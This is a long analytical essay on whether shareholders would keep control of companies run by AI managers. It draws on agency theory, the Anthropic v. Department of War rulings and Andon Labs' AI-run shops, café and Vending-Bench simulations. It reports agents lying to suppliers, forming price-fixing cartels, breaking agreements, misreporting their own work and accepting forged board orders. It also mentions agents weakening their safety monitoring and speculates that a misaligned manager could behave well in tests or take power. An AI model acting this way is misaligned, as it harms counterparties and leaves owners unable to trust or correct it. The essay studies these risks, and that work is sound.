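He also expects human oversight to shrink. Once software handles tax law better than specialists do, directors might fulfil their duties by checking that it is up to date and still better than people, much as nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. This is reasonable as far as competence goes. But unlike a calculator, an AI manager that allocates capital can favour growth over dividends, so evidence that it outperforms people does not show whose interests it serves.

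### Firms that serve shareholders too well

Obedient AI managers could benefit shareholders but harm almost everyone else. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, imagines an "algorithmic corporation" that needs no employees. He compares it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI that makes as many paper clips as possible, whatever the consequences, except that the corporation would maximize shareholder value. Such a firm would find the lowest wage each worker would accept and the highest price each customer would pay, and make suppliers bid against one another at every step of production.

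Some of this already happens under human managers. Davis reports that two ride-hailing drivers in the same airport car park might get different pay for the same trip, and that American nursing apps have nurses underbid one another for hospital shifts. In one study, 40 volunteers ordered the same items from the same shops at the same time through the delivery platform Instacart and got different prices. Instacart said it was running short-term, randomized tests.

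Human managers may press people less hard than they could, partly because they have to keep dealing with them. Suppose a warehouse worker would accept $18 an hour, but the manager pays $25 because resentful staff make the manager's own job unpleasant. If the extra $7 doesn't improve the work, it is an agency cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense, paid to the worker. An AI manager that cut the wage to $18 would be serving shareholders' financial interests. Davis's worry therefore assumes that those interests still direct the firm. His remedies fit this reading, since he looks to labour, competition and consumer law, and to disclosure of who owns and directs companies, but does not ask for stronger shareholder votes.

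However, the paper-clip comparison also suggests a way for shareholders to lose control. Bostrom's machine keeps making paper clips after its makers have enough. A firm that pursued shareholder value in the same way would carry on even if its shareholders asked it to pursue something else, so it would fail the objective test despite making them rich.

A higher share price is not always good for shareholders either. Eric Drexler, an AI researcher who joined the exchange between Critch and Christiano, said a company might raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, exploiting a shareholder who is also a captive customer, or destroying a competitor whose shares the same person owns. An investor with $10,000 in each of two rivals loses $8,000 if one rises by 20% and the other becomes worthless. People who invest through broad funds often own competing companies, so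 an AI manager that raised its own company's share price by any means would not be doing what they want.

### Who chooses and configures the AI manager

Enriques and Zetzsche object that the usual comparison sets a supposedly perfect machine against real, fallible executives, an error they call the "tech nirvana fallacy." A fair comparison would include the people who select the system, configure it and supply its data, because the system will reflect any conflicts of interest they have.

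The conflict between managers and shareholders can arise when a company buys software. A company's head of technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. Software suppliers know who in the company will choose the product, and they design it to suit that buyer. If managers do the choosing, shareholders get software that suits managers, even though nobody has tampered with it. Enriques and Zetzsche give the example of executive pay, where an algorithm could use all the available information to devise a pay package that is perfect for whoever controls the process.

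Training data can pass managers' preferences on to an AI even if everyone involved is honest. In *AI in Corporate Governance*, researchers trained a machine on many firms' investment and financial decisions to see whether it could infer the corporate objective. It learned from the managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, which is roughly what the money could have earned in its best alternative use. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for financial frictions and behavioural factors. If the true cost is 10% and an AI manager assumes 7%, it will approve a project that earns 8%, and shareholders lose $2 million a year on every $100 million invested. An AI manager could therefore learn to favour expansion from managers' records, even if it has no career ambitions of its own.

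Directors might also trust a machine too readily. Good directors learn to wonder what a chief executive has left out of a presentation. Enriques and Zetzsche fear that directors will find it harder to question information from a supposedly objective system, even if executives control its code and data, and could come under the executives' control without suspecting it.

Parts of their case are out of date. In 2020 they could argue that machines were unfit for ethical judgement and complex dealings with people, partly because they were thinking of algorithms that give yes-or-no answers. Their argument about conflicts of interest does not depend on those limits, and it becomes stronger as AI systems improve, because whoever configures a more capable system controls more of the firm.

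Even so, moving the conflict might help shareholders. A large company may have thousands of managers with their own aims. If AI systems replaced them, shareholders might only have to watch the dozen people who could change the systems' instructions. That would be easier in some ways, although each of the dozen could do far more damage. In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) concede that giving up corporate control to machines might solve the core problems of corporate governance, but add that people would by then have more pressing worries.

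### The objective given and the objective pursued

Even owners who configured the AI manager themselves would have to tell it what they want. Armour and Eidenmüller expect corporate goal-setting to become the centre of the debate about AI and corporate law. In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Wei Jiang of Emory University describes how researchers asked an AI system to design a railway network with the lowest risk of collisions, and it stopped all the trains. Jiang calls this a new kind of agency problem, because the system has no self-interest in the traditional sense and fails its principal by following the stated objective too literally. Similarly, an AI system buying back a company's shares might save money by trading in patterns that look just like insider trading, though nobody asked it to.

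Owners can correct mistakes of this kind if they notice them. Passengers would soon complain, and the railway's owners could add an instruction that the trains have to run. An AI manager would be much harder to correct if its training had rewarded behaviour that only resembled what its developers wanted, and it therefore pursued something else despite clear instructions. Nearly all the advantages over a human executive depend on how reliably training instils the intended aim, which has to be determined by experiment. An AI manager with the wrong aim might behave well in tests in order to get the job. Its copies would have the same aim, and rewriting its instructions might not change what it pursues.

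Owners might not discover the problem for years. Suppose they tell an AI manager to maximize long-run profit, but its training has led it to pursue company size instead. As long as the company has profitable warehouses to build, a manager with either aim would build them, and the owners would have no reason to complain. Once the good sites run out, a manager that pursued profit would pay out the free cash flow, while one that pursued size would keep proposing new warehouses, with forecasts to support them.

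## The view that control would pass to executives and AI suppliers

On this third view, shareholders would lose control to other people, either the executives who instruct a company's AI systems or the company that supplies them. This could happen even if the systems did exactly as they were told. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) illustrates the idea with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems and ends up with supreme power. Most viewers take the yogurt to represent AI, but Carvalho takes it to represent the small elite that AI would make powerful, and asks who would control that elite.

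### Executives who no longer need willing staff

A chief executive who wants to deceive shareholders usually needs help. Hiding a $50 million loss requires someone to alter the accounts, someone else to satisfy the auditors, and perhaps a lawyer to draft a misleading contract. Any of them can refuse, resign or report it. This check makes misconduct risky, though no company's charter mentions it.

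If the deception takes twenty people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If AI systems do the work and only two people know, the chance falls to about 10%. Real employees influence one another, so 64% is probably too high. Staff often go along with misconduct, as with the false accounts at Wells Fargo.

Staff also limit what executives can do in lawful matters, since a chief executive may have to drop a plan that the company's best engineers hate. Carvalho, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects AI to end elites' dependence on workers across society, and it could also end a chief executive's dependence on employees.

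In Galbraith's account, top officers could not easily overrule the specialists. With obedient AI specialists, a chief executive could ask for five versions of a plan and pick the most flattering one, without having to persuade any engineers. Heilbroner's objection to Galbraith, that a few people at the top really make the decisions, might then become true, but only if the executive understands what the AI systems are doing.

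AI staff might also refuse improper orders. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm, and its restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A supplier could similarly train a model to refuse to falsify accounts, or to tell the board that somebody had asked it to. Such a model might protect shareholders better than a human accountant who needs the salary and fears the boss. But the supplier would decide what the model refuses, so the firm would become more dependent on its supplier in exchange for protection from its executives.

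Obedient AI staff mainly help an executive defeat the objective and cash tests. For example, if the owners ask for dividends, the executive can have the AI systems plan an expansion and write a report explaining why no cash is available. The replacement test is harder to defeat, because banks and courts will normally recognize the board's decision to dismiss someone. It still fails if nobody gives the directors a reason to act, or if the executive holds shares with extra votes, as Davis reports Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. AI would also change the chief executive's dealings with the board, which Ferreira and Li have modelled.

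### One supplier inside thousands of firms

An AI supplier could influence a firm without owning shares in it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that the people who use an AI agent usually did not build it. The firm appears to be the agent's principal, but the model's developer, the platform that runs it or an advertiser may also have shaped its aims. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals", and they could influence the agent through its training or through the information it finds when it searches on its own. A firm that believed it alone controlled the agent would have no reason to look for such influence.

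Search engines and social media already serve advertisers as well as users, but an AI manager also signs contracts and spends the firm's money. For example, 5,000 firms might use the same AI manager and each spend $200 million a year on supplies. If an update made the manager slightly favour products from the AI supplier's business partners, and this wasted 0.5% of the spending, each firm would lose $1 million a year and together they would lose $5 billion. An auditor could easily attribute a single firm's loss to ordinary bad bargains. Someone who wanted the same favour from 5,000 human purchasing managers would have to bribe them one at a time, and some would report it.

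Suppliers could also use their power openly. Carvalho expects that a few leading AI companies could control much of the world's cognitive labour, because they can sell it anywhere without a local presence. They could then harm firms they disliked by denying them access. Carvalho also imagines AI companies gaining an edge in acquisitions and absorbing industries such as energy and logistics, which would make the suppliers owners. All this depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the best models. If catching up is easy, a supplier that abuses its customers will lose them.

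Stocker and Lehr report no case of a supplier secretly steering a corporate customer, but they argue that good performance might be no protection against it. The better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts and depends on it, and the more damage it can do if it later stops serving the user. After ten years of excellent results, a firm could have no staff able to notice the change.

A supplier's influence threatens the objective test most directly. The owners can rewrite the manager's instructions, but the supplier's training determines how the manager interprets them. The replacement and cash tests both depend on the cost of switching suppliers. If switching would cost a firm $30 million, its current supplier can charge up to $30 million more than a competitor before leaving becomes worthwhile. The owners still receive all the profit, but the higher fee has reduced it.

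### Two rulings on a supplier's influence

In 2026 the Pentagon came into conflict with Anthropic over this kind of influence. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a company that might cut off service at any time because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts.

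In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models it had supplied. Once the Pentagon was running a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A model in use also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

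A month later Anthropic lost the other case by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it considered them irrelevant because the legal definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic said it had no remote switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use systems that stayed "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion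 and deceit, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The courts applied different definitions. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the appeals case covers manipulation by "any person". The rulings also conflict less about the technology than their outcomes suggest. The California judge's findings mostly concern the copy of the model already in use, whereas the appeals majority was worried about the next version. A firm with an AI manager could put its copy beyond the supplier's reach, but it would eventually want a better model, and the supplier would have decided how that model behaves.

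Higher courts may change either result. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. The government was expected to appeal in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

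The rulings are only indirect evidence about corporations. The appeals court was applying a national-security law, and neither case depended on a claim that Anthropic had steered Claude towards its own profit. A smaller episode in the California record is closer to an ordinary company's situation. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Unlike the Pentagon's version, the commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic worked promptly with the government and other companies to solve the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice. Still, the agency needed its supplier's help before it could use the model as it wanted.

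### Contracts, self-hosting and second suppliers

A firm can write protections into its contract with an AI supplier. The contract might cap fee increases, require notice of updates, let the firm test each new version, and oblige the supplier to help with a move to a competitor. These protections cost little, but they work only against breaches that the firm can detect and prove. Anthropic had the same difficulty as a supplier. Its bans on certain military uses were purely contractual, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon was doing. Shareholders would find it about as hard to detect and prove that their AI manager slightly favoured its supplier's partners. A firm also needs bargaining power to get the terms it wants. The Pentagon could not get them from Anthropic despite an agreement worth up to $200 million, and a regional supermarket chain would presumably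 do worse.

Self-hosting gives stronger protection against sudden changes. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to accept updates, and the developer cannot switch the model off. Stocker and Lehr add that open models are easier to adapt, because closed commercial models usually restrict access to their weights. They expect mainly users with skill, data and money to benefit. Self-hosting does not remove preferences that the developer trained into the model before release, and the firm would have to find them itself.

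Self-hosting also has a disadvantage specific to shareholders. If the firm's own engineers can retrain the AI manager, the chief executive can order them to do it. A dishonest executive could have them train away the refusal of a supplier's model to help falsify accounts. Shareholders would need someone who answers to the board, and not to the chief executive, to approve changes to the model.

The Pentagon used a closed model that the supplier could not access after delivery, and it tested each replacement before use. A large company could ask for the same compromise. The tests would catch a new version that refused orders or performed badly, but probably not one that wasted 0.5% of the purchasing budget, unless the company compared thousands of the new version's decisions with another model's.

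Using several suppliers makes that comparison possible and gives the firm an alternative. If a second AI system already has the firm's records and handles a tenth of its business, the cost of switching, and with it the amount the main supplier could overcharge, might fall from $30 million to $5 million. Competitors that the firm does not already use help less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, yet the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Even a second supplier in regular use does not protect the firm if the same advertisers pay both suppliers, or if one model is so much better that the firm cannot realistically use the other.

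For most shareholders, having the firm regularly use a second AI supplier looks like the best of these protections, because it helps with all three tests and doesn't require the firm to become an AI developer. The firm would still need a contract that lets it keep its records in a form another model can read.

### How to tell human control from control by the AI-run firm

An outside shareholder might see dividends stop and find the explanations hard to follow whether control had passed to an executive, a supplier or the AI-run firm itself. The difference would show when the chief executive or the supplier tried to change the firm's policy. If the chief executive ordered the AI manager to pay out $500 million and it did so, a person had been in control all along. If it kept finding reasons to delay, or if complying would have ruined the firm, that would support the view that no person controlled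 the firm.

Where the money goes is another clue. Rising executive pay, or purchases from the AI supplier's partners at poor prices, would suggest that people had taken control. Spending retained earnings on more and more warehouses, with no obvious human beneficiary, would fit the other view better, although executives have long enjoyed running large companies and might want that growth themselves.

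A supplier's influence should also leave a pattern across firms. If 5,000 firms changed their purchasing in the week of an update, and similar firms with other AI managers did not, the update would be the likely cause. The supplier might not have intended the change, however, because models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, as the California court noted. Investigators would need the supplier's internal records to determine whether it was intended. If the supplier tried to correct the behaviour and could not, it would not be in control either.

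Human control might also be temporary. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, which is about small groups using AI to seize power, argues that such an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use other people to check them. A chief executive who had replaced every employee who might object would be in a similar position. If the AI systems later began to pursue their own aims, there would be nobody left in the company to notice and warn the chief executive.

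## What AI systems have done when put in charge of businesses

AI agents have managed vending machines, a shop, a café and many simulated companies. Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by giving them businesses to run. These businesses are tiny and have no outside shareholders, but they give some idea of how AI managers go wrong in practice and whether their failures resemble an escape from the owner's control.

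### Project Vend and its AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began as a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions, which Anthropic published in part, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent.

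The AI system Claudius lost money running a business, partly because Anthropic's employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the two companies moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They gave it customer records and a web browser, and showed it what it had paid for each item. They also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. They added machines in New York and London to the two in San Francisco. Weeks with a loss became rare, though people still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius could not pay for anything without checking with a person first.

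The sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports sales of just over $14,000 for seven machines in AI companies' offices.

Anthropic also put a second agent, called Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had spent the night writing to each other about "eternal transcendence". The shop did become profitable, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite Cash's management.

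Cash and Claudius shared many blind spots, which Anthropic considers unsurprising because they ran on the same underlying model. This is slight evidence that copies of one AI system would repeat one another's mistakes if they replaced layers of middle managers. Clothius, an agent with the separate job of designing and ordering custom clothing and other merchandise, did better, and many of its products made a decent profit.

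The most worrying failures for an owner concerned who was entitled to give orders. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organization had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that the colleague, Mihir, had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to give the post back to Cash. Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the agent. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. They also produced an official-looking document in which the board suspended Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted the decision.

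Cash gave way to anyone with a plausible document, where a human chief executive would probably have called a director to check. Owners control a firm only if its manager obeys them and ignores impostors, so on the replacement test Cash was too easy to remove.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This bias differs from the one Galbraith saw in his specialists, but it can cost owners money in much the same way, because the agent favoured whoever was talking to it and shareholders rarely take part in a company's daily conversations.

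### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs wrote in a launch post, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that running vending machines had become too easy for the best models by 2026. The company leased a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district for three years and put an agent called Luna in charge of it, with $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

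Luna, the AI agent running Andon Market, designed the shop's brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. In a post under Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This is close to delegating top management to an AI, though on a very small scale.

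The shop has done badly as a business. Early on, Good Morning America reported rent of around $7,500 a month, about $15,000 spent on stock and only $2,000 in sales. If half the price of each item were profit, the shop would have to sell $15,000 worth a month to cover the rent, before paying any wages. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had not made a profit four months after it opened.

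Luna made some simple mistakes, such as scheduling staff badly and placing large, unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, reports that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and made false statements about what it had done in the store. The false statements matter more to an owner than the unnecessary orders, because an owner who cannot visit has to rely on the manager's reports.

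Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona, which had a lease, a budget and full operating authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) also mentions 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The café had sales of 44,000 kronor, according to Distill Intelligence.

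In August 2026 Luna became, as far as Andon Labs knows, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna kept forgiving the employee because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna hurried to replace the employee with a candidate who had missed the first interview.

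Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the humans seem to have led Luna to the decision. That seems right, and it reverses the relationship Galbraith described. His specialists had knowledge that nobody above them could match, whereas Andon Labs had to remind Luna of its own rules.

Luna's authority over the staff was also weak. The employee once bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval. Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop on guaranteed pay, so if the company overruled Luna, the staff would have little reason to side with the agent. Critch and Krueger argue that dismissal works because other employees stop going along with the person dismissed. That would protect the owner here, but much less in a firm whose staff were mostly software. Andon Labs already puts a lead agent in charge of other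 agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages, according to Fortune (2026).

The shop provides some evidence that AI managers are easy to replace. Press accounts disagree about which model ran Luna in August, with Stan naming Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star naming Claude Opus 4.8. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, includes a photograph of the shop's screen showing Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs therefore changed the model at least once while the shop, its staff and the manager's name stayed the same. A company replacing its human chief executive would expect more disruption. But Andon Labs had built the software around the model, and all three models come from Anthropic, so the change is weak evidence of how easily a company could switch to a competing supplier.

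### Profit by improper means in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs can use simulations to test many models under the same conditions, without human help during a run. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

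Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 was competing against two other agents, so its result is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the upward trend is clear enough, and these agents are far more competent than the one that sold tungsten at a loss.

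They are also less scrupulous. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering over 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had been buying from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year.

In the July contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three agents charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. As soon as the other two agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarizes. To illustrate the incentive, suppose 300 customers split evenly between the agents' machines when prices are equal but all go to the cheapest one otherwise. At the agreed price, each agent would sell 100 drinks and make $65. By charging a cent less, Sol could sell all 300 and make $192.

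Vending Times reported that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, while Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also lied to suppliers about better offers elsewhere and ignored complaints that called for refunds.

Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June, also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. NeuronFeed reported that it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". Asking the model beforehand for its views on price-fixing would therefore have misled an owner about how it would act.

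All these deceptions targeted suppliers, customers and competitors, and the owner would have received the proceeds. This resembles Davis's algorithmic corporation, which serves its shareholders at everyone else's expense. In a real market, however, shareholders might well lose money from such conduct. If a cartel adds $1 million a year to profits but carries a 10% chance each year of a $20 million fine, the expected fine is $2 million a year. The cartel loses money on average, but the company will report higher profits in most years, and the board may be pleased with its manager.

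An AI manager that lies to suppliers to finish with more money might also lie to an owner who wanted to withdraw some of it, though none of the simulations tests this directly. Even without a fortune or career of its own, an AI manager may have something to gain by deceiving its owners if it has a target to reach.

It is less clear whether misconduct is profitable. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and scored worse. It still joined cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Fable 5, however, behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and also performed poorly. If better-behaved models generally scored worse, competition would push owners towards unscrupulous managers.

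Agents may behave differently when they suspect that a business is not real. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, objects that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from the real world as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. A few days before the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be correct if competition for money brings out conduct that a standard audit does not, in which case a board that relied only on the supplier's audit would have missed that conduct.

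### Competence compared with people

In 2024 researchers at Cambridge had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o act as chief executives of companies in a simulated car industry. GPT-4o beat the human players on most measures, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden market shocks. The board could judge results without following the reasoning behind them, as the buyout investors of the 1980s often did. Unlike real directors, though, it had accounts that GPT-4o could not influence, because the game kept them. GPT-4o is far behind current models, which might cope better with such shocks.

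### Whether any AI manager resisted its owner or sought growth

Some failures, like the eggs and the forgotten handbook, were simple incompetence. Much of the trouble in Project Vend, and Luna's leniency with the late employee, came from giving in too easily to customers and staff. In the cases of broken agreements, false quotes and cartels, the AI systems were trying to reach a target by improper means. Better models and stricter procedures have reduced the incompetence, and Anthropic found that firmer instructions also helped with unwise discounts. The use of improper means may be harder to eliminate, because it appears in capable models that are doing well at their assigned task.

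No AI manager in these cases openly resisted its owner. Cash submitted to a board decision that wasn't genuine. When an employee pointed out that a contract the agents were about to make was illegal under a 1958 law on onion futures, Cash cancelled the plan and apologized. Luna's false statements come closest to resistance, but nothing in the OECD's account suggests that Luna made them to keep its position or budget.

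The agents' compliance is somewhat reassuring for owners, but the agents had little reason to resist because their owners mostly wanted them to sell things at a profit, which they were already trying to do. OpenAI has reported that agents doing other kinds of work weakened their own safety monitoring, so compliance in a shop does not show how an AI manager would treat an order that interfered with what it was trying to do.

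The evidence on growth is harder to interpret. Andon Labs assigned Opus 5 a retail business, but it went into wholesaling and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose supply it controlled. Mona lost money on an event to gain exposure. When the business consisted mostly of a small fridge, Cash sent Claudius a message that ended with "Build the empire" and listed a quarterly revenue target of $15,000.

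Galbraith's technostructure wanted growth even when it reduced profit. These moves don show the same preference, because each could also have been a way to make more money. In the same message, Cash banned prices below a 50% margin, which a manager that cared only about size would be unlikely to do. Anthropic had Claudius expand to New York and London because employees in other offices felt left out.

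A better experiment would put an agent in a market where every additional machine loses money, and let it either pay its cash to the owner or keep expanding. The owner could also ask for half the balance midway through the year. An agent whose only aim is to maximize the final balance would have a reason to argue, delay or understate what it holds. Andon Labs could probably run this test with its existing tools, and it would be more relevant to shareholder control than another record score.

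### How far a small shop resembles a listed corporation

Andon Labs owns all of its shop. It also holds the lease, employs the staff, built the agent's software and can read the agent's records. An investor who owns a thousandth of a large company has none of these advantages and little reason to spend money acquiring them. A business with one owner cannot have the problem Berle and Means described, in which shareholders are scattered and none of them finds it worth fighting the management.

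The shop is also too simple for Galbraith's problem to arise. Its founders can look at a shelf of unsold candles and see that the agent has ordered too many. In a company with 400 warehouses, the same mistake might be spread over thousands of orders, each based on a sensible forecast, and the directors might need another AI system to find it.

A business that loses money cannot become financially independent. Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, nearly three times the budget that Andon Labs gave Luna, so the shop will need either much better sales or more of its owner's money. The owner can end the experiment by declining to pay. Shareholders do not have this power over a firm that finances itself from retained earnings.

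Skyfall AI buys small firms for its own AI system to run, which could eventually provide evidence from established businesses with customers and earnings. Its press statements about these firms are not independent evidence, because it has a commercial interest in reporting success. Skyfall also both owns the firms and supplies their AI. Even if its system obeyed it perfectly, that would not show whether a system from an outside supplier would obey ordinary shareholders.

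The record may also exaggerate some risks. Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters were trying to trick the agents, and most customers of a real shop would not spend months doing that. Barmann sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing, and a start-up that wants attention has a reason to publicize the exploding eggs rather than an uneventful week of sales. Many of the early failures came from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

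## Whether pay, training and dismissal can bind an AI manager

The agents that ran Andon Labs' businesses mostly pursued what their owner wanted, so nobody had to give them a reason to obey. Shareholders cannot count on that with human executives, so they use bonuses, shares and the threat of dismissal to bring executives' interests closer to their own. Economists have a standard formula for the size of the bonus, and its derivation shows what a manager must be like for pay to work.

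### How large a share of profit a manager should get

Suppose a manager's effort e adds e million dollars to profit, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount that averages zero and has variance v. The owners see the profit but cannot tell effort from luck. They therefore pay a fixed sum a plus a share b of the profit:

pay = a + b × (e + luck)

The manager would want to be paid ce²/2 to make up for effort e, where a higher c means that hard work is more unpleasant. The manager also dislikes pay that depends on luck. Under the usual assumptions, that risk is as bad for the manager as losing rb²v/2, where r measures risk aversion.

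The manager works harder until another unit of effort costs as much as it earns. It earns b and costs ce, so the manager chooses e = b/c. The owners know this when they set b. The fixed sum only divides the gains between the two sides, so the owners want the b that makes the total gain largest:

total gain = b/c − b²/2c − rb²v/2

These terms are the extra profit, the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. Raising b slightly increases profit at the rate 1/c, but it also increases the cost of effort at the rate b/c and the cost of risk at the rate rbv. The owners should stop when the costs rise as fast as the profit, which happens at

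b = 1/(1 + rcv)

If r is 2 and both c and v are 1, the best share is one third, and the arrangement creates about $167,000 of value. A manager who got the whole profit would work three times as hard, but the effort and the risk would cost more than the extra profit, leaving a total loss of $500,000. If the manager does not mind risk, r is 0 and the best share is 1, so the owners in effect sell the business to the manager for a fixed fee. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) derives this rule as the simplest case of a more general one.

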